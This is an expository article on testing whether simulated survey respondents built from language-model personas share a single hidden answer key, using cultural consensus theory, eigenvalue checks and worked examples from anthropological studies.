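# Testing whether sampled language model personas share one hidden answer key

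## Why a crowd of simulated people may be one point of view repeated

A language model produces text piece by piece, picking each piece at random according to probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. Researchers and companies now use these models to simulate surveys by putting a description of a person, called a persona, into the prompt (the text the model receives) and telling the model to answer as that person. A few hundred personas yield a few hundred completed questionnaires, which may reflect only one point of view with random variation around it, even though they look like an opinion poll. Cultural consensus theory, a family of statistical models that anthropologists began to build in the 1980s, can help test for this. It uses the agreement among informants' answers to infer whether the informants, here the personas, share one unseen set of answers, called the answer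 key.

Suppose a researcher writes 200 personas, such as a retired farmer who goes to church every week and a young nurse who votes for the left, and asks each one 40 agree-or-disagree questions about values. On a typical question, 160 personas agree and 40 disagree. No two personas give the same set of 40 answers. Most readers would take this for a population with a majority view and a sizeable minority.

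A model whose answers did not depend on the persona could produce the same table. Such a model might have one favoured answer to each question and give it with probability 0.8, whatever the persona. The 40 favoured answers are then the answer key, and each persona departs from it on about 8 questions, chosen at random. Two personas match on a given question with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so they differ on about 13 of the 40. The chance that any two of the 200 questionnaires are identical is about 0.4%. Around 40 personas dissent on each question, but which ones do so varies at random, and a persona that dissents on divorce is no more likely than the others to dissent on euthanasia.

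We can't tell from a simulated poll's percentages whether the personas share one answer key. If the model's probability of agreeing on each question matched the share of the real public that agrees, every percentage would be right even though there was only one key. For an 80% result from 200 respondents, the usual formula gives a sampling error of about 5.5 percentage points either way. In the simulated poll, that figure would describe how precisely the poll had measured the model's own probabilities, and using 2,000 personas would only make that measurement more precise.

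### Simulated survey samples

The idea of polling a language model in this way goes back to *Out of One, Many* by Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022). They turned the ideology, party, race, sex and other attributes of real respondents to American surveys into short first-person backstories, and had GPT-3, a model from 2020, continue the text. They called the result a silicon sample. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) list the method's practical advantages as answers within minutes, a fraction of the cost of fieldwork, and access to groups that are hard or expensive to reach.

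Simulating survey respondents is cheap. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to simulate each of 2,012 Singaporean respondents to the World Values Survey 30 times. The 60,360 sets of answers cost roughly 300 or 600 dollars, depending on the method. Simulated answers have also reached the news. New Statesman (2026) reported that an Axios article in March had cited a statistic on trust in doctors and nurses that came from Aaru, a New York start-up that questions AI-generated personas instead of people.

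Argyle and colleagues say their method depends on the assumption that the model's texts come from a combination of many probability distributions, which a suitable backstory can select among, rather than from a single overarching one. Some of their evidence supports this. When asked for four words that describe Democrats, one persona with a strong Republican's backstory gave answers that included "Socialist" and "Communist", while one with a strong Democrat's backstory gave answers that included "Young" and "Poor". So personas do change the answers on at least some subjects, and a model that ignored them completely would be an extreme case.

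In another of their tests, human judges thought that 61.7% of the lists written by people and 61.2% of those written by GPT-3 were the work of a person. This is good evidence that a single GPT-3 list looks human-written. But it doesn't show how many points of view the lists contain, since a thousand lifelike lists could all be variations on two or three originals.

### Where the randomness comes from

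Formally, a language model is a conditional probability distribution, p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), where each x is a token (a word or part of a word). Given all the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The software draws one, appends it to the text, and repeats. In an example from Argyle and colleagues, "home" is likely after "Can you come" and "bananas" is not, while the reverse is true after "Can you eat". A persona is also earlier text, and it can change the probability of "agree" a great deal, a little or not at all.

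Because the draw is random, a second run (a new generation from the same prompt) may end in a different answer. Differences between runs of the same prompt are called sampling noise. Their size depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its most likely words. A temperature of T raises every probability to the power 1/T and then rescales them to add up to 1. If two answers have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1, the ratio between them is 4 to 1. At temperature 0.5 the ratio becomes 16 to 1, and the more likely answer comes up 94% of the time; at temperature 2 the ratio falls to 2 to 1, or 67%. For the 200 personas, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would cut the dissenters on each question from 40 to about 12. At temperature 0, where the software always takes the most likely token, there would be none. Since a software setting can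 remove this dissent, it would be odd to call it a disagreement about values.

A researcher who sets the temperature to zero to see what variety is left may still get different results from repeated runs. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to the way servers process many users' requests together. The number of requests in a batch changes with the load, and the batch size affects the order in which the chips add up numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different total. Some providers also block the setting. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, a request to Claude Opus 5 that sets a non-default temperature returns an error, and Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) give the same warning for Claude Haiku 5.5.

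Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. A random choice early in that reasoning can change the final answer, so the simple formula above no longer gives the final odds from the temperature. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) lists four choices that may alter a silicon sample: the model, the temperature and reasoning effort (counted as one choice), the amount of demographic detail, and how the answer scales are presented. It is safer to measure the noise directly by running each persona several times.

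### Reading the table of answers

Any test starts from the response matrix, a table with one row per informant and one column per question. In the example, the matrix has 200 rows and 40 columns, and each cell is 1 for "agree" or 0 for "disagree".

The correlation between two rows measures how closely they rise and fall together across the questions. It is 1 when the rows are identical, 0 when one row doesn't help predict the other, and −1 when every answer is reversed. If the key in the example has 20 agrees and 20 disagrees, two rows that share it will correlate at about 0.36 on average. With only 40 questions, individual pairs will commonly fall 0.15 above or below that. Some pairs of personas will therefore seem to agree closely and others hardly at all, by chance alone.

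With 200 rows there are 19,900 such pairs, too many to read one by one. Eigenvalues summarize them by measuring the sizes of the main patterns in the table of correlations. The largest eigenvalue belongs to the pattern that accounts for the most of the table, the next to the pattern that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. For 200 rows the eigenvalues add up to 200. In the one-key example the largest would be roughly 75 and the next only 6 or 7, which is about what noise alone produces with this many rows and so few questions. If half of the personas instead followed one key and half another, and the two keys agreed on just 20 of the 40 questions, the table would have two large patterns, with eigenvalues of about 40 each. In both cases, the percentages on the individual questions might look ordinary.

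### Four accounts of the variation

Real tables will be messier than these, and there are four accounts of why their rows differ.

In the simplest case, all the personas share one answer key and their answers differ only by random noise, as in the example. The persona has no effect on the answers, so two runs of the farmer differ as much as a run of the farmer and a run of the nurse.

On the second account, the model has a few answer keys. It might have one for religious conservatives and another for secular liberals, and a persona's description only determines which one applies. The 200 personas then amount to two or three respondents. Answers from personas in the same group differ only by noise, however different their life stories are.

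The third account is that the model computes its answers from a few cues in the persona. Age might shift the answer on one question, religion on another, and party on most of them. This allows more variety than a few keys do: three cues with two values each already give eight combinations, and cues such as age can vary by degrees. But all of that variety comes from the cues. Change the farmer's job, home town and hobbies, leave his age, religion and party as they were, and he gives the same answers apart from noise. Suchecki and Florès argue for a description of this kind. They built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from the attributes of one real participant in the European Social Survey, and found that the persona fixed the synthetic answers much more firmly than it fixed the answers of the matched people. (The few-keys account is in a sense a special case, with a single cue that acts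 as a switch.)

The remaining possibility is that personas have lasting individual differences, as people do. Two real churchgoing farmers of the same age and party still disagree about many things, and if a pollster comes back a month later, they will mostly disagree about the same things. A persona would likewise have to differ from others with the same main attributes, and differ in the same way on each new run. This is hard for a language model because a new run carries no memory of earlier ones, so any lasting difference has to come from the persona's text.

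A single run can make a persona's opinions look stable when they aren't, and only a repeat run can reveal this. Lam and colleagues reviewed 75 preprints and found that 66 put questions to the model a few at a time, clearing its memory in between, while 17 collected a large set of answers in one go (eight did both). When the model gets the whole questionnaire at once, a chance answer to question 3 becomes part of the text it uses to answer question 30. The answers may then be as consistent as one person's opinions, but a second run of the same persona may produce different opinions that are just as consistent.

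These accounts may both be true, and which one fits better may depend on the subject. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to portray some answers as nearly universal. We would expect exaggerated group differences from a few keys or a few cues, while near-unanimity looks more like one key with very little noise. It seems quite possible that the same model does both in the same survey.

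### The ethnographer's problem

Anthropologists faced a similar problem long before language models. An ethnographer who asks villagers about illnesses or plants often gets contradictory answers and, unlike a teacher marking a test, has no answer key and no independent way to tell who is well informed.

The anthropologist James Boster studied agreement among informants by leading Aguaruna people in Peru through gardens of manioc, a root crop, and asking them what kind each plant was. He concluded that the more an informant agreed with the others, the more that informant knew. He found that women knew more than men, and that women from the same kin and residential groups gave more similar answers than unrelated women did. When he repeated the test, the informants who had agreed most with the group the first time were also the most consistent with their own earlier answers, as one would expect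 if they were reporting something they knew and the rest were partly guessing.

Agreement is weaker evidence of knowledge among personas than among Boster's informants. Each informant had learned about manioc independently, so the plants were a natural explanation for why their answers converged. Personas drawn from one model all depend on the same learned probabilities. They would agree with each other, and with themselves on a retest, even if those probabilities matched nothing outside the model. Their agreement can show that they share an answer key, but not that the key is correct.

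In 1986 Romney, Weller and Batchelder, in *Culture as Consensus*, turned Boster's kind of reasoning into a formal model that estimates each informant's knowledge and the answer key together. In their example, tennis players who know the game give much the same answers to questions about it, while people who don't know it give widely varying answers. Weller (2024), in *A. Kimball Romney*, traces the model's ideas further back. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how a jury's accuracy depends on its members' competence, and in 1910 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that the agreement between two respondents is a function of how well each agrees with the true answers. The 200 personas illustrate Spearman's point. Each row correlates at about 0.6 with the hidden key, so two rows correlate at about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. An investigator who has only the rows can measure the 0.36 and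 take its square root to learn how closely the personas match the key.

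## How agreement among informants reveals their knowledge and the answer key

The square-root calculation works for the 200 personas because they all follow the key equally closely, but some villagers know far more about illnesses than others. Romney and colleagues therefore gave each informant a separate competence, D, the probability that the informant knows the key's answer to a question. Informants guess when they don't know the answer, so an informant with D = 0 guesses every answer and one with D = 1 reproduces the whole key.

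The method estimates the informants' competences and the answer key, along with the probability that each inferred answer matches the key. It can get all this from the response matrix only because the model strictly limits how the answers can arise.

### Three assumptions

Common truth means that one fixed key applies to every informant. This rules out samples with two camps that hold opposite beliefs, and questions of taste, where there may be no shared answer. Apart from chance variation, any two informants should agree at least as often as two guessers would. Competence can't be negative, so the model can't represent someone whose firm beliefs contradict the key.

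Local independence means that, once the key is fixed, one informant's answers carry no information about another's. If someone with the key marked every answer right or wrong, the informants' original answers would correlate because they all know parts of the same key, but their marks should not. Informants violate this assumption when they confer, copy, or pick up the same mistake from the same source. Their answers then match more often than their knowledge explains, so the method overestimates their competence.

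Equal difficulty means that an informant has the same D on every question. This assumption fails if a questionnaire mixes questions everybody can answer with questions hardly anybody can. Romney and colleagues call it a strong assumption and suggest possibly replacing it with the weaker assumption that informants who do better on one part of the questionnaire also do better on the rest. Even the weaker assumption could fail if half the questions were about tennis and half about sailing, since an expert on one may know nothing about the other.

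The simplest form of the model also assumes unbiased guessing. If a question has L possible answers, a guesser picks each with probability 1/L.

### From matches to competences

An informant gives the key's answer either by knowing it, with probability D, or by not knowing it and guessing right, with probability (1 − D)/L. The chance of a correct answer is therefore

D + (1 − D)/L.

On a multiple-choice test with five options, an informant with a competence of 0.7 should get 0.7 + 0.3/5 = 76% of the questions right. The 200 personas gave the favoured answer 80% of the time on questions with two options, which corresponds to a competence of 0.6, since 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8. (Nothing in that example literally knew 60% of the answers and tossed a coin for the rest, but the two processes produce the same data.)

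A teacher who has the key can run this formula backwards. If T is the share of correct answers, then D = (LT − 1)/(L − 1), a standard correction for guessing in aptitude tests. An ethnographer has no key and so no T, but can count how often two informants give the same answer. Informants i and j can match in three ways:

- Both know the answer, with probability DᵢDⱼ.
- One knows it and the other guesses it, with probability Dᵢ(1 − Dⱼ)/L + Dⱼ(1 − Dᵢ)/L.
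- Neither knows it and their guesses coincide, whether on the right answer or a wrong one, with probability (1 − Dᵢ)(1 − Dⱼ)/L.

The sum simplifies to

DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ)/L.

Two informants always match if both know the answer, and match with probability 1/L if at least one is guessing. The answer key no longer appears in the formula. For two of the personas, the formula gives 0.36 + 0.64/2 = 0.68, the match rate from the earlier example.

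Solving for the product DᵢDⱼ gives the match rate corrected for guessing. If M is the share of questions on which two informants match, the estimate of DᵢDⱼ is (LM − 1)/(L − 1). For true-false questions this is 2M − 1, which is 0 for two informants who match half the time and 1 for two who always match.

One pair of informants is not enough to determine their competences, because a product of 0.36 could come from competences of 0.6 and 0.6 or of 0.9 and 0.4. Three informants are enough, because they give three products. If we multiply the two products that involve informant 1 and divide by the third, we get D₁². N informants give N(N − 1)/2 equations, one for each pair, for only N unknown competences. Four informants give 6 equations and 41 give 820.

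Because of chance variation, no set of competences will satisfy all of these equations exactly, so Romney and colleagues look for the closest fit with a technique called minimum residual factoring. The computer adjusts the informants' competences until the product of each pair's competences is as close as possible to that pair's corrected match rate, measured by the sum of the squared differences across all pairs. It leaves out the diagonal of the table, where each informant is paired with themselves, because everyone matches themselves on every question however little they know. Batchelder and Romney (1988), in *Test Theory Without an Answer Key*, call the technique just a trick for getting a least-squares solution. The spare equations also make it possible to check whether there is only one key. If there is, a single number per informant should account for the whole table apart from noise,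 and the next section explains how to judge whether it does.

### Four students

Romney and colleagues tried the method on questions whose answers they already knew. They took 40 questions of medium difficulty from a published set of 300 general-information questions, turned them into true-false statements, and gave them to 41 students in the student union at the University of California, Irvine. For a worked example they picked four students, numbers 2, 5, 9 and 29, two who knew a lot and two who didn't.

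Students 2 and 5 gave the same answer to 27 of the 40 questions, a match rate of 0.675. Their corrected match rate is therefore 2 × 0.675 − 1 = 0.35. The same steps for the other pairs give the third column below. Factoring then gave competences of 0.36, 0.90, 0.76 and 0.12, and the last column shows their product for each pair.

| Students | Matches out of 40 | Corrected match rate | Product of estimated competences |
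|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 5 | 27 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 2 and 9 | 25 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 2 and 29 | 22 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 5 and 9 | 34 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 5 and 29 | 21 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 9 and 29 | 23 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

Every product is within about 0.06 of its target, or roughly one match in 40. The real key gives competences of 0.35, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.25 for the same students. So the method separated the strong students from the weak ones without using the real key, although its estimates were too high for student 5 and too low for student 29.

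We should expect errors of this size with 40 true-false questions. The sampling error of a match rate of 0.675 is about 0.07, and the correction for guessing doubles it, so the 0.35 for students 2 and 5 is uncertain by about 0.15 either way. Questions with more possible answers are more informative because people who guess rarely give the same answer. When Romney and colleagues repeated the test with fill-in-the-blank questions, one of them gave about as much reliability as five true-false questions.

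### Weighing the answers to find the key

Once each informant has an estimated competence, Bayes' rule turns their answers into a probability for each possible answer in the key. Suppose two informants have competences of 0.8 and 0.2. On a true-false question they are right with probability 0.9 and 0.6. Before hearing from them, the investigator gives "true" and "false" equal chances. Both informants then answer "true". If the key says "true", the probability of this is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54; if it says "false", both must be wrong, and the probability is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. The probability that the key says "true" is therefore

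0.54 / (0.54 + 0.04) = 0.931.

If the better informant had said "true" and the other "false", the same calculation would give 0.857. The better informant's answer alone would give 0.9, so the weaker informant's answer changes the result only a little in either direction.

With more informants, the rule becomes a weighted vote. Each informant's vote is weighted by the natural logarithm of the odds that the informant is right, which for true-false questions are (1 + D)/(1 − D). The investigator adds the weights of everyone who said "true" and subtracts the weights of everyone who said "false". A positive total means that the key's answer is "true". An informant with a competence of 0.8 has a weight of 2.20, one with a competence of 0.2 has a weight of 0.41, and one who only guesses has a weight of zero.

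The four students' weights are about 0.77, 3.04, 2.02 and 0.26. Student 5's weight, 3.04, almost equals the other three combined. On one question, student 5 answered "true" and the others answered "false", so the estimated probability of "false" was only 0.5001, although "false" was the right answer.

The weighted vote got 37 of the 40 answers right. It gave its answer a probability of 0.99 or more on 28 questions, and all 28 were right. All three errors came from the ten questions on which the students split two against two. A simple majority vote would have left those ten undecided and matched the weighted vote on the other thirty. Weighting got seven of the ten right, where tossing a coin would be expected to get five. Students 5 and 9 each got 36 right on their own, so adding two poor informants at least did no harm.

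The stated probabilities warrant some caution because the calculation treats the estimated competences as exact. On six questions, students 5 and 9 both said "true" while the other two said "false". The method put the chance of "true" at 0.983 each time, but the correct answer to one of the six was "false". Student 5's estimated competence of 0.90 was too high.

### Forty-one students and the star of *Spartacus*

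With all 41 students, the method used 820 pairs. The competences it estimated from matches correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from the real key. Romney and colleagues also ran it on two university exams. The correlation was 0.978 for 60 students on a test with five options per question, and 0.89 for 35 students on a test with four.

The method recovered the correct answer to 39 of the 40 questions. It failed on the statement that the actor who played Spartacus was called Burton. The actor was Kirk Douglas, but most of the students answered "true", and the method put "true" in the key. The method's probabilities were so close to 0 or 1 across the test that Romney and colleagues found them uninteresting, and nothing in them indicated the mistake. The shared error probably also raised the students' estimated competences, because the method counts matching answers as evidence of knowledge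 even when both students are wrong. Competence averaged 0.54 when estimated from matches and 0.49 when calculated from the real key.

If the aim is to describe what a group believes, the *Spartacus* answer isn't an error. Oravecz, Faust and Batchelder (2014), in *An Extended Cultural Consensus Theory Model to Account for Cognitive Processes*, take this view of survey questions on science and ageing. They estimate the public's key, which researchers can compare with the scientific answers to find shared misconceptions. Competence here measures how closely a respondent follows the public's key, so a respondent who knew more than the public would score lower.

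Real informants rarely fit the assumptions exactly, so Batchelder and Romney also tested the method on simulated informants that did. They generated answers to 50 questions from ten informants with competences between 0.5 and 0.9, and repeated this 100 times for each combination they studied. The average estimates fell within 0.02 of the true competences. Individual estimates were much less precise, with a standard deviation of about 0.13 at a competence of 0.5 and 0.06 at 0.9. But knowing the answer key would hardly improve them, since most of this error comes from lucky and unlucky guesses.

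### How many informants are enough

Romney and colleagues used the model to calculate the smallest number of informants needed to recover an answer key. According to their table, nine informants with an average competence of 0.7 have at least a 95% chance of identifying the correct answer to any given true-false question at a confidence of 0.99 or higher.

This figure is easy to check. An informant with a competence of 0.7 is right 85% of the time. If the nine split six to three, the odds that the majority is right are (0.85/0.15)³, or about 180 to 1, a probability above 0.99. A five-to-four split gives a probability of only 0.85. So the method settles a question correctly when at least six of the nine are right, which happens about 97% of the time.

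Nine is a small sample by the standards of test construction, where a well-known textbook of the time recommended 300 to 1,000 people. The model works with so few because it has to determine only one answer per question and because its assumptions are strict. The table treats the informants' competences as known, and Batchelder and Romney note that somewhat more informants are needed when the investigator has to estimate those competences from a limited number of questions. They also prove that a mixed group does no worse on average than a uniform group with the same mean competence, because the extra weight given to the experts more than makes up for the others' ignorance.

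Larger samples don't protect against shared mistakes. If 60% of students believe that Burton played Spartacus, questioning 4,000 of them instead of 40 will only make the wrong answer look more certain.

### When questions differ in difficulty or guesses lean one way

Unequal difficulty tends to inflate the estimates of competence. In an extreme case, everyone knows the answers to half of the questions and nobody knows the answers to the other half, so each informant's average competence is 0.5. The corrected match rate is 1 on the easy half and 0 on the hard half, which also averages 0.5. The method treats this average as the square of the competence, so it estimates competence at 0.71. Romney and colleagues report that even fairly large differences in difficulty had little effect in their simulations. They still advise against relying too much on the inferred answer to any single question,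 because that question may differ from the others in ways nobody has noticed.

Batchelder and Romney sketched an extension that gives each question an easiness, e, and replaces an informant's competence, D, with De/(1 − D + De). An informant with a competence of 0.5 then has a 67% chance of knowing the answer to an easy question (e = 2) and a 33% chance for a hard one (e = 0.5). In *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to data labelled by online workers. They compare labelling such data to sitting a test whose correct answers nobody yet knows. On most of their six datasets, the abilities and difficulties they estimated without the true labels correlated highly with the estimates they made using those labels.

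Biased guessing is a more serious problem for agree-disagree surveys, where some people say "agree" whenever they're unsure. Two informants who know nothing and guess "true" 90% of the time match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so their corrected match rate is 0.64. The method would estimate each informant's competence at 0.8, although it is actually zero.

Batchelder and Romney remedy this by replacing the match rate with the covariance between two informants' answers. Covariance measures how much more often two people say "true" to the same questions than expected from their overall rates of saying "true". For the two informants who know nothing, it is zero on average. In the model it equals π(1 − π)DᵢDⱼ, where π is the share of questions whose answer in the key is "true", and the guessing biases cancel out. But the investigator has to know or assume π. Writing about half of the statements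 to have the expected answer "true" and half "false" makes π = 0.5 a reasonable assumption.

The students in the general information test seem to have had biases of this kind. Batchelder and Romney divided 40 of them into ten groups of four and fitted the model with and without a separate guessing bias for each student. The estimated chance of guessing "true" averaged 0.54, close to even, but varied widely between students, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Some of that spread must be noise, since each fit used only four students and 40 questions. The model without guessing biases still fitted nine of the ten groups adequately.

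Some respondents say "don't know" instead of guessing. Many earlier researchers replaced these responses with a coin flip or another makeshift answer, which adds noise and hides the difference between uninformed and misinformed people. Oravecz and colleagues instead added willingness to guess to the model, defined as the probability that a respondent who doesn't know the answer will guess rather than say "don't know". The model estimates this probability separately from the respondent's competence.

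### Ratings and rankings

The formal model described so far handles true-false questions, multiple choice and short written answers. Many surveys instead ask for a rating, such as how acceptable an action is on a scale from 1 to 7. Two people who give a 5 and a 6 have nearly agreed, but a count of matches would score them the same as two people who give a 1 and a 7.

For ratings and rankings, researchers use the informal model. They correlate each pair of informants' rows and factor the table of correlations as before. This relies on Spearman's rule that the correlation between two rows equals the product of their correlations with the key. Oravecz and colleagues note that the rule also holds in the formal model. In the informal model, competence is the estimated correlation between an informant's ratings and the key, and the key is an average of everyone's ratings that gives more weight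 to the more competent informants. The model makes no assumptions about knowing and guessing, so it needs no correction for guesses. However, its competences are not probabilities of knowing an answer, and it does not provide a Bayesian probability for each question in the key.

Correlation also ignores the level of the ratings. Suppose one informant rates three actions 1, 2 and 3 for acceptability and another rates them 5, 6 and 7. Their correlation is 1, so under the informal model they would count as sharing a key perfectly, even though one condemns all three actions and the other approves of them. They share only an ordering of the actions from worst to best. Applying the formal model to their yes-or-no verdicts would show no agreement at all. Whether a set of personas appears to share one key therefore depends on which version of the model is used.

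### Juries and doctors

In Condorcet's jury theorem, as McCoy and Prelec (2016) state it, each member of a group votes for the better of two options with probability p greater than 0.5. The majority is then more likely to be right than a single member, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. If nine voters are each right 85% of the time and vote independently, the majority is right 99.4% of the time. Condorcet took p as given and counted every vote equally, but Romney and colleagues estimate a separate probability for each informant and use it to weight that informant's votes.

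Majority voting depends on people being right more often than wrong. If the nine voters had a p of 0.4, the majority would be right only 27% of the time, and larger groups would do even worse. The cultural consensus model needs a similar assumption because the response matrix would look the same if every answer in the key were reversed and every informant were wrong as often as they now seem to be right. Batchelder and Romney suggest choosing the version of the key in which most informants do better than chance. The ambiguity grows with more than two possible answers and a more flexible model of errors. In *Consensus Modeling*, Betancourt (2023) points out that the labels of K unordered answers can be arranged in K! ways, or 120 ways for five answers.

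The other closely related model comes from medicine. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) wanted to measure the error rates of people who compile patients' records without knowing the patients' true responses. Their model gives each observer a table of probabilities, now known as a confusion matrix, that shows how likely the observer is to record each answer for each possible true answer. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating the true answers from the current error rates and re-estimating the error rates from those answers, until neither changes. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains that the model's central assumption is local independence, which the anthropologists also assumed. For true-false questions the two approaches are nearly equivalent, because a two-by-two confusion matrix contains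 the same information as a competence and a guessing bias if the observer does better than chance.

Dawid and Skene's model became a standard tool for combining online workers' labels, and researchers now apply it to language models that grade other models' output. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, argues that Dawid and Skene's model needs too much data for this job, because each judge's confusion matrix has 20 free probabilities on a five-point scale, and a few hundred graded items leave only a few observations for each entry. Ahn's alternative uses the order of the grades and needs five numbers per judge, one for reliability and four for the judge's cutoffs between grades. On three benchmarks, its scores correlated more closely with human ratings than those of the other score-combining methods Ahn tested, including Dawid and Skene's.

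## How to check that there is only one answer key

Suppose three informants share one key and have competences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Apart from noise, each entry in the table of their corrected match rates is the product of two competences. The entries off the diagonal are 0.54, 0.27 and 0.18, and every row is a multiple of the list 0.9, 0.6, 0.3. A table like this has only one pattern, or factor. Each informant's loading on the factor measures how closely that informant follows the pattern. Here the loadings are the competences, so none can be negative. The factor's eigenvalue is the sum of the squared competences, and anything else in the table must be noise.

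The 41 students who took the general information test fit this description well. Their competences averaged 0.54 with a standard deviation of 0.17, so their squares add up to about 13.1. Romney and colleagues report that the five largest eigenvalues were 13.95, 2.71, 2.28, 2.06 and 1.96. The first is slightly higher than 13.1 because noise adds to it. All the loadings on the largest factor were positive, and the eigenvalue ratio (the largest eigenvalue divided by the second largest) was 5.1.

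If the students had followed two different keys, match rates would have been high among students with the same key and low between the two groups. One number per student can't fit both, so fitting them would have required a second large factor.

### The customary thresholds

Romney and colleagues said the largest factor should be all positive and several times the size of the next, and the remaining factors should be small and shrink slowly. Later papers give specific ratios. *Against Idealism/Contra Consensus* (Aunger, 1999) lists the criteria as a ratio of at least 3 to 1 between the first and second factors, a reasonably high average competence and no negative competences. *Consensus Analysis and Subcultural Variation* (Gatewood and Cameron) uses a ratio of about 3.5 to 1 and an average loading of at least 0.50. Advice based on newer, Bayesian versions of the model is to look for a ratio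 of about 5 to 1.

The rule against negative loadings matters because a high ratio can also come from two camps with opposite keys. A single factor describes both camps, with positive loadings for one and negative loadings for the other. Mueller and Veinott (2008), in *Cultural Mixture Modeling*, ran the check on 19 US Senate votes that a trade union federation had chosen as important to its members. The largest factor accounted for 92% of the variance and was 25 times the size of the next. Anyone who looked only at that ratio would have concluded that Democrats and Republicans agreed, but more than half of the senators had negative loadings.

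A sample can pass both tests even if a small camp follows an unrelated key. Suppose 80% of informants follow one key, 20% follow an unrelated one, and everyone is equally competent. Noise aside, the two largest eigenvalues are proportional to the sizes of the camps, so their ratio is 4 to 1. The minority's loadings on the largest factor are about zero rather than clearly negative. With a threshold of 3 to 1, a separate camp of up to a quarter of the sample can therefore go undetected.

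Gatewood and Cameron's survey of residents' views on tourism in the Turks and Caicos Islands had a similar result. The 277 respondents had a ratio of 4.5, an average loading of 0.499 and nine negative loadings, which Gatewood and Cameron call a marginal consensus. But for the 40 respondents from North and Middle Caicos alone, the ratio was 2.3 and eight loadings were negative. Two keys that partly overlap can also look like one. A separate set of 29 residents had a ratio of 3.4 and no negative loadings, yet a cluster analysis divided them into a cautious group and an enthusiastic group.

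Researchers have also applied the thresholds loosely. Aunger cites a published study that claimed consensus with ratios of about 2.5 to 1, while Romney and colleagues hesitated to call their students' general knowledge a cultural pattern when the ratio was 5 to 1.

### Contagion and remedies in Guatemala

The best-known example of the check both passing and failing comes from interviews in a Guatemalan town by Susan Weller, one of Romney's co-authors. She asked women which of 27 diseases were contagious, and which needed hot remedies and which needed cold ones. Twenty-four women answered the questions on contagion and 23 answered those on remedies.

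For the questions about contagion, the four largest factors explained 69%, 8%, 5% and 3% of the variance, and all loadings on the largest factor were positive. Competence averaged 0.82. All 24 women said that arthritis, colic, diabetes, kidney pain, gastritis and rheumatism were not contagious, and that measles, whooping cough and smallpox were. The model classified each of the 27 diseases as contagious or not contagious with a probability above 0.9999.

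On remedies, the factors explained 0.23, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, and 11 of the 23 loadings on the largest factor were negative. The average correlation between two women's answers was 0.13, compared with 0.69 on contagion. The women weren't unanimous about any disease. Romney and colleagues considered whether there were two separate cultures, so they repeated the analysis on the 12 women with positive loadings. But the factors then explained 0.24, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.13, and some loadings were again negative. They concluded that the women shared no coherent set of beliefs about hot and cold remedies.

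Mueller and Veinott reached a different conclusion from the same answers. They fitted models with one to seven groups of women, penalizing each additional group. The best model for the contagion answers had one group, but the best for the remedy answers had two. Those two groups broadly agreed about 13 diseases and disagreed about the other 14. For those 14, one group tended to prescribe hot remedies for contagious diseases and cold ones for the rest (the correlation between contagion and hot remedies was 0.79), while the other did the opposite (−0.85).

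The signs are opposite partly because Mueller and Veinott selected the 14 diseases on which the groups disagreed. But that selection doesn't explain why both groups' answers followed contagion so closely, and two opposed rules seem a better explanation than general confusion. The two rules can't be seen in the percentages, because between 10 and 15 of the 23 women rejected a cold remedy for each of the 14 diseases, which is about what we would expect if every woman had tossed a coin.

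Given enough data, a failed check rules out a single key but leaves open whether the informants have several keys or none. Dividing the women by the sign of their loadings probably failed because the two largest factors were almost the same size. A little noise can then mix the factors, so that the signs no longer separate the groups. Knowing something about the informants can help identify the groups. *When there is more than one answer key* (Hruschka, Sibley and colleagues, 2008) reports two sets of beliefs about bleeding after childbirth in rural Bangladesh, one associated with traditional birth attendants and the other with professionally trained attendants.

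### What chance alone produces

Random answers also have a largest factor, and its size depends on the numbers of informants and questions. A fixed threshold doesn't adjust for this. The last column of the table below gives an estimate, from random matrix theory, of the share of the variance that the largest factor would explain if the same number of informants had answered by tossing coins.

| Answers | Largest factor | Second factor | Largest factor from coin tosses |
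|---|---|---|---|
| General information: 41 students, 40 questions | .34 | .07 | .09 |
| Contagion: 24 women, 27 diseases | .69 | .08 | .14 |
| Remedies: 23 women, 27 diseases | .23 | .20 | .14 |
| Remedies: the 12 women with positive loadings | .24 | .22 | .20 |

Both main factors for remedies are well above the level expected from coin tosses, so the women's answers contained more than one pattern. The figures for the 12-woman subset are almost the same, but with so few women they are only a little above chance.

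Researchers can get a baseline for their own data by shuffling each informant's answers separately and recomputing the eigenvalues. This keeps the number of times each informant said "agree" but removes any agreement about particular questions. After 1,000 repetitions, they can see how often chance produces a largest eigenvalue as big as the one in the real data.

Beating this baseline shows only that the informants agree about something. To test for a single key, researchers need to know how large the second eigenvalue would be if there were only one. They can estimate this by repeatedly generating new answers from the model, using the estimated key and competences. For 41 students with competences like those in the general information test, the second eigenvalue should be about 2.5. The observed value was 2.71, so there is little sign of a second key.

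The same calculation for contagion gives a second factor of about .04 if all the questions are equally difficult, but the actual figure was .08. Unequal difficulty probably explains much of the gap. The women agreed almost completely about most of the diseases, and much of their disagreement concerned tonsillitis, amoebas, malaria and polio. Noise produces larger factors when it comes from only a few questions.

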